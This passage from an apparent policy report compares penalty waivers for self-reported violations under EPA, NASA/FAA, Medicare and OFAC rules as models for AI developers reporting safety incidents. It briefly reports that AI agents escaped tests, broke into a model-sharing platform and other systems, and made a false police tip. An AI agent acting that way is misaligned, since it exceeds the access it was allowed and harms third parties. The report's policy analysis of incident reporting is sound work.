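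A race to confess also requires each company to know that others have something to confess. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities with one another, which could give them that knowledge. But a few companies that deal with each other constantly might instead reach an understanding that none of them will report. In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. If AI developers made a similar pact about safety, it could be a cartel, and the ordinary leniency program would give each of them a reason to expose it.

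The second race, between a company and its own employees, is easier to reproduce because it needs only one company. Glad observes that far more people can know about collusion through software than about a traditional cartel, including the engineers, data scientists and product managers who worked on the tool. Many employees can likewise know that an AI agent has escaped a test. Rewarding the first of them to report would give a developer a reason to report before its staff did, even if no other company was involved, provided that the reward outweighed the risk of losing a well-paid job.

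## Environmental and aviation regulators that waive penalties for reported violations

A factory that emits too much of a chemical, or a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, usually has no partner who might confess first. Their regulators have had to attract reports without the race to confess that drives cartel leniency, as would a regulator dealing with a lone AI developer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives much of the penalty for companies that disclose their own violations. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

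### What EPA waives and what it still collects

EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000). The policy separates the part of a civil penalty that recovers the company's economic gain from the violation, such as the return on money it should have spent on a filter, from the punitive part. EPA calls the punitive part, which is everything above that gain, the "gravity-based" penalty. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the punitive part, and a company that meets all but the first, which concerns how it found the violation, pays a quarter of it. Either way, EPA generally won't recommend prosecuting the company, though the Justice Department makes the final decision and individual employees can still face charges.

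EPA keeps the right to collect the economic gain from a violation because companies would otherwise have less reason to comply on time, just as taxpayers would pay late if they owed no interest. Companies that delayed their spending would also have an advantage over competitors that obeyed the law. EPA may waive the gain too if it is insignificant.

This rule strongly affects which violations are worth reporting. Let E be the economic gain, F the punitive part and p the chance that EPA detects the violation. For a company that meets all nine conditions, reporting costs E and silence costs p(E + F), so reporting is cheaper only if

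F > E(1 − p) / p.

The punitive part must be more than 1.5 times the gain at p = 0.4 and more than nine times the gain at p = 0.1.

Suppose a company has run a plant for four years without a $1 million filter. At 7 percent simple interest, delaying the purchase was worth $280,000, and the company also saved $50,000 a year in running costs, for a total gain of $480,000. With a 10 percent chance of detection, reporting saves money only if the punitive part of the penalty exceeds $4.32 million. The true threshold is higher, because a company that reports must also buy the filter. Each further year adds $120,000 to what the company still owes if it reports. If the punitive part grows in proportion, the length of the violation doesn't affect the decision. If a legal maximum stops it from growing, companies have less reason to report older violations, as happens with cartels once the fine reaches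 its cap.

A company that files a form late, by contrast, saves a few hours of staff time, so almost any punitive fine is enough to make reporting worthwhile. The violations that companies disclose fit this pattern. Researchers compared them with the violations EPA finds through ordinary enforcement and concluded that the disclosed ones were relatively minor, and that more than 90 percent involved reporting or recordkeeping. Some companies may also disclose small violations to distract inspectors from large ones, as Pfaff and Sanchirico feared.

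An AI regulator that copied EPA's policy would probably see the same split. A developer that files an incident report three months late gains almost nothing from the delay, so the waiver would remove nearly the whole fine. A developer that skips a safety evaluation to release a model two months early may earn a great deal, and it would have to give up that gain even if it reported the violation. The regulator would therefore hear about late paperwork but few skipped evaluations.

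### The nine conditions

| Condition | What EPA requires |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system |
| Voluntary discovery | It didn't find the violation through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required |
| Prompt disclosure | It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law requires |
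| Independent discovery | It came forward before an inspection, information request, lawsuit or whistleblower's report |
| Correction | It fixed the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedied any harm |
| Prevention | It agreed in writing to prevent a recurrence |
| No repeat violations | No similar violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five |
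| No serious harm | The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no order or settlement |
| Cooperation | It gave EPA the information it needed and hid or destroyed no evidence |

The 21 days run from discovery, so a company that has just found a ten-year-old violation can still qualify. But EPA treats a violation as discovered once anyone who works for the company has reasonable grounds to suspect it, even if that person doesn't actually suspect it. So a company is too late if one of its engineers had good reason to suspect the violation two years ago and told nobody. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, OpenAI's reporting period would probably have begun with the first warning sign in late May 2026 and ended before the agents reached Hugging Face.

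EPA relaxes its reporting deadline for companies that plan to audit several sites. If a company and EPA agree on the audit's timing and scope beforehand, EPA ordinarily allows enough time to complete and review it. A similar arrangement would suit an AI developer searching two years of agent logs, since the search might turn up dozens of possible safety failures in a week.

EPA's requirement that companies discover violations voluntarily would be awkward for an AI regulator to copy. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to keep track of serious incidents, so a regulator that excluded violations found through required monitoring might exclude most of what it wanted to learn about. EPA applies the condition only to how a company finds a violation, so one found voluntarily can still qualify even when the law then required the company to report it.

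A company also loses the waiver if the authorities or a third party act before it reports. Under the fourth condition, even a broad information request covering several sites generally disqualifies the violations at those sites. Companies can't predict when this will happen, so they have a reason to report quickly. If the European Commission had offered similar terms, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have lost them for anything covered by its October 2026 requests.

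EPA counts the three-year period for repeat violations from the date the government or a third party notified the company of a specific violation, not from the date of the violation itself. So a company that finds it has made the same mistake for six years is not a repeat offender if nobody had pointed the mistake out. But a penalty reduction counts as notice, so a company that has used the waiver can't use it again for a similar violation at the same site for three years. Companies therefore do better to search thoroughly and disclose everything at once than to disclose in installments.

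By 2000, EPA had never used the exclusion for serious harm to refuse a disclosure. The law often requires immediate reports of the worst events anyway, including unpermitted releases of hazardous substances.

### What the policy doesn't protect

EPA describes the policy as guidance that creates no enforceable rights, and it can depart from the policy in a particular case. Some companies asked for a binding regulation, but the agency declined because the policy was working well and was easier to amend.

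EPA promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations. This partly addresses the fear the Coors case created, when Colorado used the brewery's own review against it. EPA can still demand information once it has independent evidence of a violation. It also publishes the agreements it reaches under the policy, so neighbors and competitors can read them.

Some states went further and passed laws that keep audits secret or grant immunity to companies that disclose. EPA opposes both kinds of law, arguing that they weaken enforcement and hide hazards from the people they affect. Guerrero and Innes found that sweeping immunity increased pollution, which supports EPA's position on immunity. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013), summarizing what appears to be the same research, adds that reduced penalties also lowered the number of inspections, while immunity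 generally raised it.

EPA gives better terms to companies that buy a plant and find violations that began under the previous owner. The 21-day disclosure period can't begin before the purchase, and EPA offers special incentives for a "clean start". According to *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), a law firm's note, EPA may also waive the part of the penalty based on what the previous owner gained by delaying spending. A new owner has less to hide and didn't choose to break the rule, so forgiving these violations does little harm to deterrence.

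### Who discloses, and whether they improve

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed, under EPA's policy, actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In an EPA survey of companies that had used the policy, 88 percent said they would use it again. The survey left out companies that had considered disclosing but decided not to, and their answers would have been more informative.

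*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) addresses the choice more directly, using a dataset of disclosures under the policy to study how enforcement affected them. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently subjected them to enforcement measures or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported, so both the threat of enforcement and the leniency appeared to matter.

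The link with enforcement may also arise because regulators go where they expect violations, and facilities with more violations have more to disclose. Other research on the policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use. It did find that large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones, perhaps because they can better afford audits.

In a follow-up study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether facilities behave better after they disclose violations. They compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that hadn't, and followed both groups for up to five years. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. Any difference in how the two groups changed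 is the effect of disclosing and committing to self-policing, provided they would otherwise have changed in the same way.

| Change after disclosure, compared with matched facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental and other one-time toxic releases | Down 20% | Down 23% | No significant change |
| Clean Air Act inspections | Down 17% | Down 23% | No significant change |

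Annual releases fell by about 0.35 at facilities that had averaged 1.7. A clean record meant no violation or enforcement action in the year of disclosure or the two years before. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by an estimated 7 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the two kinds of facility differ is only suggestive for releases (p = 0.06) and stronger for inspections (p = 0.02).

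Matching can't rule out that companies disclosed because they had already decided to clean up, in which case disclosure didn't cause the improvement. The facilities also report their own releases, and the category includes releases from cleanups and natural disasters. In the published article, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that disclosers improved their legal compliance and environmental performance, and that their lighter inspection was justified.

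The results bear on the worry that a report attracts inspectors. Toffel and Short interviewed a former EPA attorney who said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a red flag, and inspectors who disagreed with one another about it. On average, though, inspectors visited disclosers less often. If a developer's chance of detection fell by 17 percent after a report, from 0.4 to about 0.33, its expected fine for a breach the following year would fall by 7 in the earlier example. (An inspection rate isn't the same as a chance of detection, so this is only a rough guide.)

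EPA and the states can reward disclosure with fewer inspections only because they inspect facilities regularly. A regulator that never inspects can't offer that reward, and the penalties it waives are ones companies didn't expect to pay. Today's General Counsel's *Leveraging the EPA's Audit Policy for Compliance and Risk Reduction* (2025) describes a shift under the Trump administration toward voluntary disclosure and away from aggressive enforcement. If *Coerced Confessions* is right, less enforcement will eventually bring fewer disclosures, however generous the discount. EPA's inspectors could also judge a disclosure against years of inspection records, but no authority yet has such records for a frontier AI developer.

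### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while descending toward Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program to collect reports of near misses and promised to limit penalties for those who reported. Pilots and air traffic controllers were wary because the FAA also writes the rules, investigates violations and suspends licenses. A pilot who reported a mistake was giving evidence to the agency that could end their career, and had no way to check that the report had stayed out of the enforcement files.

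NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976 so that the FAA does not receive the reports itself. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA acts as a third party between the FAA and the people who report. NASA had expertise in crew error and no authority over crews' licenses. Its staff analyze each report, remove identifying details, and publish what they learn. Anyone can submit a report, including cabin crew and mechanics.

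A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports, or information derived from them, in disciplinary action. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an earlier version of the program's guidance, lists crimes and accidents as exceptions. NASA tells people not to submit reports about either, and passes any it receives to the authorities with the names attached.

### What a pilot gains by reporting

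Confidentiality protects the report itself, but the FAA may learn of the same mistake elsewhere, for example from a controller who saw the plane at the wrong altitude. The pilot can then claim a waiver of the penalty under these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
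- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains, within ten days of when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

NASA stamps the date on part of the form and returns it to the pilot, who can use it to prove the report was on time even though NASA has not kept the pilot's name.

The law firm Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* stresses that the waiver covers only the sanction. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule and put the finding on record. That finding normally disqualifies the pilot from another waiver for five years, though the pilot can still submit any number of reports.

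Suppose a pilot counts a suspension as a loss of 100 and a recorded violation as a loss of 20, and the FAA has a 40 percent chance of learning about the mistake on its own. The expected loss is 48 if the pilot stays silent (40 percent of 120) and 8 if the pilot reports (40 percent of 20). NASA doesn't pass on the pilot's identity, so a report doesn't raise the chance of detection, and q, the chance that it exposes earlier mistakes, is zero. A pilot with a long history of unreported errors therefore has as much reason to report the latest one as a pilot with none. This is the main reason the scheme avoids the conflict between lookback and reporting that EPA and the IRS face.

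### The six-month limit

The FAA generally has six months after a violation to tell a pilot what action it proposes. If it takes longer, the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, can dismiss the complaint as stale. The FAA can still proceed if it had good cause for the delay, such as discovering the violation late and then moving quickly, or if the public interest warrants a sanction. The limit also doesn't protect a pilot whose conduct raises real doubt about their qualifications. For fines against airlines, the usual five-year federal limit applies.

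In theory, a short limitation period encourages people to wait in the hope that it will expire before they are caught. Pilots who do this lose their protection, because the ten-day deadline for reporting to NASA passes long before the six-month limit. They must usually decide whether to report before they know if the FAA has noticed anything. AI regulators could do the same without shortening their own limitation periods, by protecting only developers that report soon after becoming aware of an incident.

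NASA received about 400 reports a month in the scheme's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total, according to its safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Part of this growth is probably administrative. Where airlines already collect safety reports from their staff, NASA arranges for them to forward the reports electronically, so one report can count in both systems, according to a NASA filing on the program's paperwork.

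The number of reports shows that people in aviation trust the scheme enough to use it, but not how many accidents it has prevented. As of 2004, neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national program for evaluating the scheme, according to a government review that Toffel and Short cite.

### Southwest Airlines and the disclosure that nobody checked

NASA's scheme is for individuals. An airline that discovers its own violation can report it directly to the FAA under a separate program, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. If the FAA accepts the disclosure, it closes the case without a fine. The airline has to stop the violation as soon as it finds it and then fix the underlying cause.

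In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. It had flown those planes on nearly 60,000 flights over the previous nine months. The airline should have grounded them until it inspected them. Instead, the FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest's maintenance accepted the disclosure and let the planes keep flying, and they made another 1,451 flights over the next nine days. Six of the planes had cracks.

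Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took their concerns outside their office and testified to a congressional committee in April 2008. The Transportation Department's inspector general told the committee that the FAA office had become too collaborative with Southwest. The office had repeatedly let the airline disclose violations of this kind without making sure it had fixed the underlying problem. A month before the hearing, the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine for flights both before and after the disclosure. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

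The fine shows that a company can still be penalized after a regulator accepts its disclosure if it hasn't met the conditions. Southwest could fairly complain that an FAA official had approved what it did. An authority that wants companies to rely on its promises has to check the conditions when it makes the promise, because other companies will see enforcement a year later as a broken promise.

The FAA also ordered a check of other airlines' compliance with its safety orders. In April 2008, American Airlines canceled more than 3,000 flights to inspect and correct wiring on its MD-80 jets. The disclosure program had been running for years but had not revealed the wiring problem.

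Several reforms followed:

- Disclosures now need a supervisor's approval after the inspector's first review. Congress wrote this into law in 2012, and required inspectors to verify that the airline's solution deals with the underlying cause and that the same problem hasn't come up before.
- Former FAA inspectors must wait two years before representing an airline they oversaw in its dealings with the agency. Southwest had used a former inspector to manage its relations with the FAA.
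- Congress set up an office within the FAA to investigate safety complaints from employees. The agency later added a confidential reporting program for its own safety staff.

An independent panel appointed by the transportation secretary in 2008 supported keeping the voluntary programs, so the reforms left the waiver in place and added checks on the officials who accept disclosures.

EPA has a similar weakness. According to JD Supra's *Agency Watchdog*, about 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and EPA denied the penalty relief they sought fewer than 12 times. Most of these facilities may have deserved relief, since most disclosures are minor. But EPA's online portal now processes routine disclosures automatically, and its inspector general recommended national guidance on screening them for significant concerns. An AI regulator with a small staff would also be tempted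 to accept reports without examining them.

### Separating the body that learns from the body that punishes

The FAA could not win pilots' trust while it both collected reports of their mistakes and suspended their licenses. Moving the collection to NASA removed that conflict, but NASA can only warn the FAA and the industry about hazards such as a confusing approach chart. It can't ground a plane or make an airline fix anything. If a mechanic at Southwest had told NASA about the missed inspections, NASA could have passed on the hazard without the mechanic's name, and the FAA would still have had to find the planes and ground them. Separating collection from enforcement therefore works best for mistakes that are already over, because a violation that still endangers people has to reach someone with the power to stop it.

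Under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Programs, representatives of the FAA, the airline and usually the employees' union review reports from airline employees together, so the regulator learns about the problem and can insist on a correction. Trust remains an issue. AINonline's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023) describes a notice in which the agency again assured participants that it would take no legal enforcement action against them, to attract more maintenance companies and charter operators.

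Separation also reduces accountability. Because the reports carry no names, the FAA can't use them to identify a pilot who keeps making the same error. Passengers can't find out which crew or airline was involved, and someone who suffered a loss can't use NASA's files to prove a claim. This is tolerable in aviation because the FAA has other evidence. Controllers and radar track aircraft independently of their crews, and accident investigators recover flight recorders. The waiver applies only to the penalty, so the FAA can still use this evidence to put a violation on record.

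An AI regulator has much less evidence of its own. A developer's logs are often the only full record of what an agent did, so if a confidential body could get them but the regulator couldn't, the developer might never be held responsible. The regulator could reduce this risk by protecting the report but leaving the logs open to ordinary investigation, as Congress did for reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would then get less protection than pilots, because a regulator that suspected an incident could order them to hand over the evidence.

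Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and many incidents are distinctive. A report that an unnamed company's agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models in July 2026 would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. Near misses that never left the company's own systems would be easier to disguise, but an employer could still easily identify the engineer who reported one if only five people had worked on the test.

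A separate body also needs its own funding. Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that some pilots worried about cuts when the government sought comments on NASA's scheme in 2025, although officials had told the pilots' association that the review was routine. If the funding ended, the FAA could go back to collecting the reports itself, but it would be asking pilots for the trust they withheld in 1975.

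## Medicare overpayments and trade sanctions: two cases in which the lookback length was itself decided or changed

US officials recently shortened one proposed lookback period and lengthened an existing one. For Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, regulators proposed ten years but settled on six after hospitals and doctors objected. For trade sanctions, Congress extended the limitation period from five years to ten. The Medicare rule requires the reporting company to search for overpayments itself, while the sanctions rules require companies to keep the records an investigator would need.

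### The duty to return Medicare overpayments

Since March 23, 2010, hospitals, doctors and laboratories that receive too much money from Medicare have had to report and return it within 60 days of identifying the overpayment. The duty covers honest mistakes, including Medicare's own.

A provider that knowingly keeps the money past the deadline can be liable under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each violation. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Private whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. *Medical Lab to Pay Over $20 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* (Smoak, 2026) describes a laboratory that agreed to pay over $20.5 million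 to settle claims that it had billed another federal health agency falsely and knowingly avoided repaying the money.

### From ten years to six

The 2010 law doesn't set an age after which a provider may keep an overpayment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed a ten-year limit in *Medicare Program; Reporting and Returning of Overpayments* (2012). It chose ten years because that is the longest the government can have to sue under the False Claims Act. CMS argued that this would recover enough money while still letting providers close their books eventually. Before the proposal, providers that had done nothing wrong typically repaid about four years of claims, according to the National Law Review (2012).

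The lookback was the chief complaint about the proposal, as a trade report posted by Morgan Lewis (2012) put it. Providers objected that a limit designed for fraud made no sense for billing errors. They also said it would force them to keep every record for ten years, retrieve old files from retired computer systems, and check old claims against billing codes that had since changed. The staff who understood those claims might have left long ago. Most of the alternatives they suggested matched a rule that already existed:

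| Suggested lookback | What it would match |
|---|---|
| 3 years | The limit on Medicare's own contract auditors |
| 4 years | The usual limit for reopening a claim for good cause |
| 5 years | How long hospitals must keep medical records |
| 6 years | The more common False Claims Act limit |
| 7 years | How long most providers were said to keep billing records |

CMS adopted a six-year lookback period in the final version of *Medicare Program; Reporting and Returning of Overpayments* (2016). Many providers already kept their records for six or seven years, so CMS expected the rule to add little to their costs. It still called ten years justifiable. CMS knew the burden on providers but had no data to estimate how much money either period would recover.

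The six-year lookback runs backward from the day the provider identifies the overpayment, so the oldest claims drop out as time passes. That could reward delay, as the moving window in the offshore tax programs did, but a provider that delays investigating after a warning risks liability for deliberate ignorance. If an auditor finds overpayments in a three-year review, the provider still has to check all six years itself.

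CMS treated early reporters fairly when it changed the lookback period. Companies that had already disclosed improper referrals through its program, which looked back four years, did not have to come back to report the fifth and sixth years. Reopening those cases would have encouraged other companies to wait until the rules were final before reporting.

### When a provider has "identified" an overpayment

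The 60 days start when a provider has identified an overpayment, but the 2010 law doesn't define "identified". A court first interpreted the word in 2015, in *Kane v. Healthfirst*. The case concerned Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, where the same duty applies. A software fault at Healthfirst, an insurer, had led a group of New York hospitals to bill Medicaid wrongly. After the state comptroller asked about a few claims, the hospitals asked an employee, Robert Kane, to look for more. In February 2011 he emailed managers a list of more than 900 suspect claims worth over $1 million and said the list needed further checking. The hospitals fired him four days later and took two years to repay the money, mostly as the comptroller flagged more claims.

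The hospitals argued that Kane had found only possible overpayments, about half of which turned out to be real. The judge ruled that a provider identifies an overpayment when it is put on notice of a potential one, since otherwise it could avoid the deadline by never finishing its analysis. He added that prosecutors would have little reason to pursue a provider that was working quickly to check such a list. The hospitals settled in 2016 for $2.95 million.

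CMS's 2016 rule gave providers slightly more leeway. A provider had identified an overpayment once it had worked out the amount, or should have done so with reasonable diligence, and it normally had up to six months to investigate. A provider that did little or nothing to check its own billing had failed to exercise reasonable diligence if an overpayment turned up. Some providers had warned that the proposal would discourage audits, since an audit could create liability. CMS worried about what it called the "ostrich defense", in which a provider avoids the duty by making sure it never learns of an overpayment.

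A federal court struck down a similar diligence standard for private Medicare insurers in 2018 because it punished mere carelessness. CMS then rewrote its own rule. Since January 2025, the test has been whether the provider knowingly received or kept the money, which the National Law Review says removes the concern that ordinary negligence alone could trigger the duty to report and return it. The current rule (eCFR, *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*) also pauses the 60-day deadline while a provider investigates in good faith whether the same cause produced other overpayments. The pause ends when the investigation does, or at the latest 180 days after the provider identified the first overpayment. A provider therefore has at most about eight months, roughly what it had before.

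Under the revised rule, a provider that has never audited its claims is at less risk than it was in 2016, though one that ignores a hotline complaint is still at risk.

### The lower multiplier for coming forward

A provider that made an honest mistake returns the money to a Medicare contractor and pays nothing extra. A provider that may have broken the law can use a protocol run by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. According to McKnight's, a trade magazine for nursing homes, the inspector general generally requires at least 1.5 times the government's loss, reasoning that those who cooperate "deserve to pay a lower multiplier". In 2021 the inspector general doubled the minimum settlement, to $20,000 for most matters and $100,000 for kickbacks, according to Snell & Wilmer, a law firm. Entering the protocol pauses the 60-day deadline.

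The inspector general can also bar a provider from federal health programs, which would ruin many of them. The National Law Review reports that the parties in the 330 cases resolved from 2016 to 2020 were released from that threat. But the protocol doesn't routinely release them from the False Claims Act, whereas disclosure to the Justice Department does, according to *Reporting Misdeeds*, a trade article. One office usually can't waive another's penalty. The Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services seem to be working on this problem. The inspector general updated the protocol in October 2026, and *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026) reports that a joint pilot may let health care companies pay less than half the usual fines.

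### How far back one billing error leads

Suppose a clinic notices that it billed one visit under the wrong code and received $100 too much. It checks 50 similar visits and finds the same error in ten. The clinic has been making this error for more than ten years and bills 5,000 such visits a year, so it has probably been overpaid about $100,000 a year.

Returning $100 would not be enough, and neither would returning the $1,000 from the sample. CMS expects the provider to estimate the whole amount, which it can do by sampling and extrapolation. Assume that searching costs $10,000 for each of the past six years and $50,000 for each earlier year, because the older records sit in a retired system. If the clinic says nothing and investigators find out that it knew, it owes three times the overpayments. (The per-claim penalties would add more.)

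| Lookback | Cost of searching and repaying | Cost of silence if caught | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $440,000 | $1,200,000 | 37% |
| 6 years | $660,000 | $1,800,000 | 37% |
| 10 years | $1,260,000 | $3,000,000 | 42% |

Extending the lookback from four years to six does not change the last column, because the repayment, the search cost and the triple damages all grow in the same proportion. Extending it to ten years makes reporting less attractive only because old records cost more to search. The providers' complaints about retired computer systems therefore concerned the part of the lookback that matters most for reporting.

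The clinic is worse off if it has known about the error for two years, because it would then probably need to use the protocol and pay 1.5 times the loss. A six-year disclosure would cost $960,000 and be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught were above 53 percent. That chance may be higher than the clinic thinks, because its billing staff know about the error and a whistleblower's share of $1.8 million would be at least $270,000.

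### What the Medicare counts show

CMS's program for disclosing improper referrals comes closest to a test of how lookback length affects self-reporting, because its lookback went from four years to six after the 2016 rule. The program covers doctors who refer patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest. According to CMS's *Self-Referral Disclosure Protocol Settlements*, CMS settled 102 disclosures in 2016, 48 in 2017 and 36 in 2018. McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm, counts 314 in 2024 and 244 in 2025.

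The figures don't establish whether the longer lookback caused the fall or the later rise, because they count the cases CMS closed each year, not the disclosures it received, and a case can wait years for a decision. They do show that such a program can keep operating with a six-year lookback.

The inspector general's protocol handles fewer cases. Kaufman & Canoles' *Tracking OIG Enforcement* counts 127 settlements from January 2025 through May 2026, or about 90 a year, while CMS estimated in 2012 that 125,000 providers would return overpayments in a typical year. Nearly all Medicare self-reporting therefore consists of routine refunds that carry no penalty, and this routine is probably a large part of why providers report.

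### Sanctions: from five years to ten

US sanctions forbid Americans to do business with certain countries, companies and people. Most sanctions rest on two laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act. On April 24, 2024, Congress extended the limitation period for civil and criminal cases under both laws from five years to ten.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, said that July that the extension covers only violations whose time limit had not already expired. A violation from March 2019 can no longer be punished, but one from May 2019 remains punishable until May 2029. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that a legislature can't revive an expired criminal case. The lookback is therefore still growing. In December 2026 it reaches back a little over seven and a half years,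 and it won't reach the full ten until April 2029.

OFAC halves the base penalty, the starting point for a settlement, for companies that come forward in serious cases. In ordinary cases the discount is often larger. For a single forbidden payment of $150,000, its guidelines give roughly these figures at the 2025 rates:

| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not self-disclose | $200,000 | $378,000 |
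| The company self-disclosed | $75,000 | $189,000 |

OFAC doesn't count a disclosure as voluntary if the government already knew about the violation or a substantially similar one. A company also risks losing the penalty discount for voluntary disclosure if what it discloses is materially incomplete. If it discloses last year's payments but not those from 2020, it may lose the discount on both. So in practice, it has to investigate as far back as the limitation period runs.

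Longer limitation periods are of little use without evidence. Since March 12, 2025, OFAC has required companies to keep records of transactions covered by sanctions for ten years, up from five. By that date, a company could lawfully have destroyed its records from before March 2020, although OFAC can still penalize violations from as early as April 2019.

### What ten years does to the decision to disclose

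In 2024, lawyers expected companies' internal investigations, and the disclosures based on them, to reach further back. They also advised companies making acquisitions to check ten years of the target's dealings. More investigation makes disclosure more expensive, but a company can no longer expect the time limit on an old violation to run out soon.

Suppose a company finds a recent violation that would carry a penalty of 100 if OFAC discovered it and 50 if the company disclosed it, and OFAC has an 8 percent chance of discovering it each year. With a five-year lookback, the chance of discovery is 34 percent, so the expected penalty for staying silent is 34 and the company doesn't disclose. With a ten-year lookback, the chance is 57 percent and the expected penalty rises to 57, so the company discloses.

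In this example, the longer limitation period changes the company's decision only if the company also has to keep its records. If it could destroy its files after five years, and the yearly chance of discovery then fell to 2 percent, the total chance over ten years would be only 40 percent and silence would again be cheaper. Even if the company keeps its records, disclosure saves only 7, and a long investigation could easily cost more than that.

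Settlement counts can't yet show which effect is stronger. OFAC announced between 12 and 26 penalties and settlements a year from 2019 to 2024, with 17 in 2023 and 12 in 2024. The drop can't be attributed to the new law, because sanctions cases often take years to settle and those from 2024 mostly began with decisions companies had made under the five-year limit. The totals also exclude the many cases OFAC closes with a private warning letter. In addition, the sanctions on Russia since 2022 created many more rules that companies could violate.

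The number of disclosures OFAC receives each year would be far more informative, but OFAC doesn't regularly publish it. If it did, disclosures to the Commerce Department would be a good comparison. The 2024 law did not change export controls, which Commerce enforces with a five-year limit and its own discount for self-disclosure, and many of the same companies deal with both agencies. If disclosures to OFAC rose or fell relative to disclosures to Commerce, the longer limit would be a plausible reason.

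### Keeping and searching AI agent logs

For AI developers, the closest equivalent of billing records is the log of what an agent did. The European Commission can still have the power to fine a developer years after that log is deleted, because the AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for keeping the automatic logs of high-risk systems. The code of practice requires developers to keep safety records for five years, but this appears not to cover the raw logs of a test in which nobody noticed anything, and Anthropic found its break-ins in logs of this kind.

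A duty to keep logs raises both the chance that an unreported breach is discovered (p in the earlier model) and the chance that a report exposes older incidents (q), because the evidence will still be there. Suppose retention raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 and q from 0.8 to 0.9. With the earlier fines, developers with up to four past years of breaches would then report, instead of only those with one. This works only if an outside evaluator or regulator might ask for the logs. Otherwise, keeping them would raise q but leave p about the same.

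Developers could respond by recording less. The sanctions rule guards against this by requiring companies to make and keep a full and accurate record of each transaction. A similar rule for agents would have to specify what the log contains. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, since many logs contain customers' files and conversations. A regulator could require long retention for internal tests and the company's own use of agents, where most of the 2026 incidents happened, and a much shorter period for customers' data.

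A duty to search old logs needs more care because it falls on exactly the companies that come forward. It would be sensible to borrow Medicare's limit, under which a provider that finds an error has to look only for others with the same or a similar cause. Medicare also pauses the deadline during that search. An AI developer shouldn't get that pause for the incident it has found, since an agent may still have access to someone's servers, but it could have it for older ones. The limit's drawback is that a search confined to one kind of failure can miss others, as Anthropic's July search missed the false police tip.

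Sampling makes the Medicare search affordable, but it helps AI developers less. A clinic needs only a total, so it can check 50 visits instead of thousands. A developer that searched 1 percent of its logs and found two break-ins could estimate that there had been about 200, but it couldn't warn the other victims without searching the rest. AI models can do much of that reading, and Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs within days of OpenAI's announcement. The expense of searching old records, which persuaded CMS to drop the ten-year lookback, is therefore a weaker objection for AI developers, provided they still have the logs.

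## Proposed protections for AI developers who report

A developer that reports a safety failure today can't predict the consequences, because neither the AI Act nor the state laws guarantee a lower penalty for reporting. Several groups have proposed protections, usually as part of a plan to get developers to report more, and mostly with future incidents in mind. None of the proposals below includes terms for breaches from earlier years among its main recommendations, although old breaches often make a first report risky.

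### What the proposals offer

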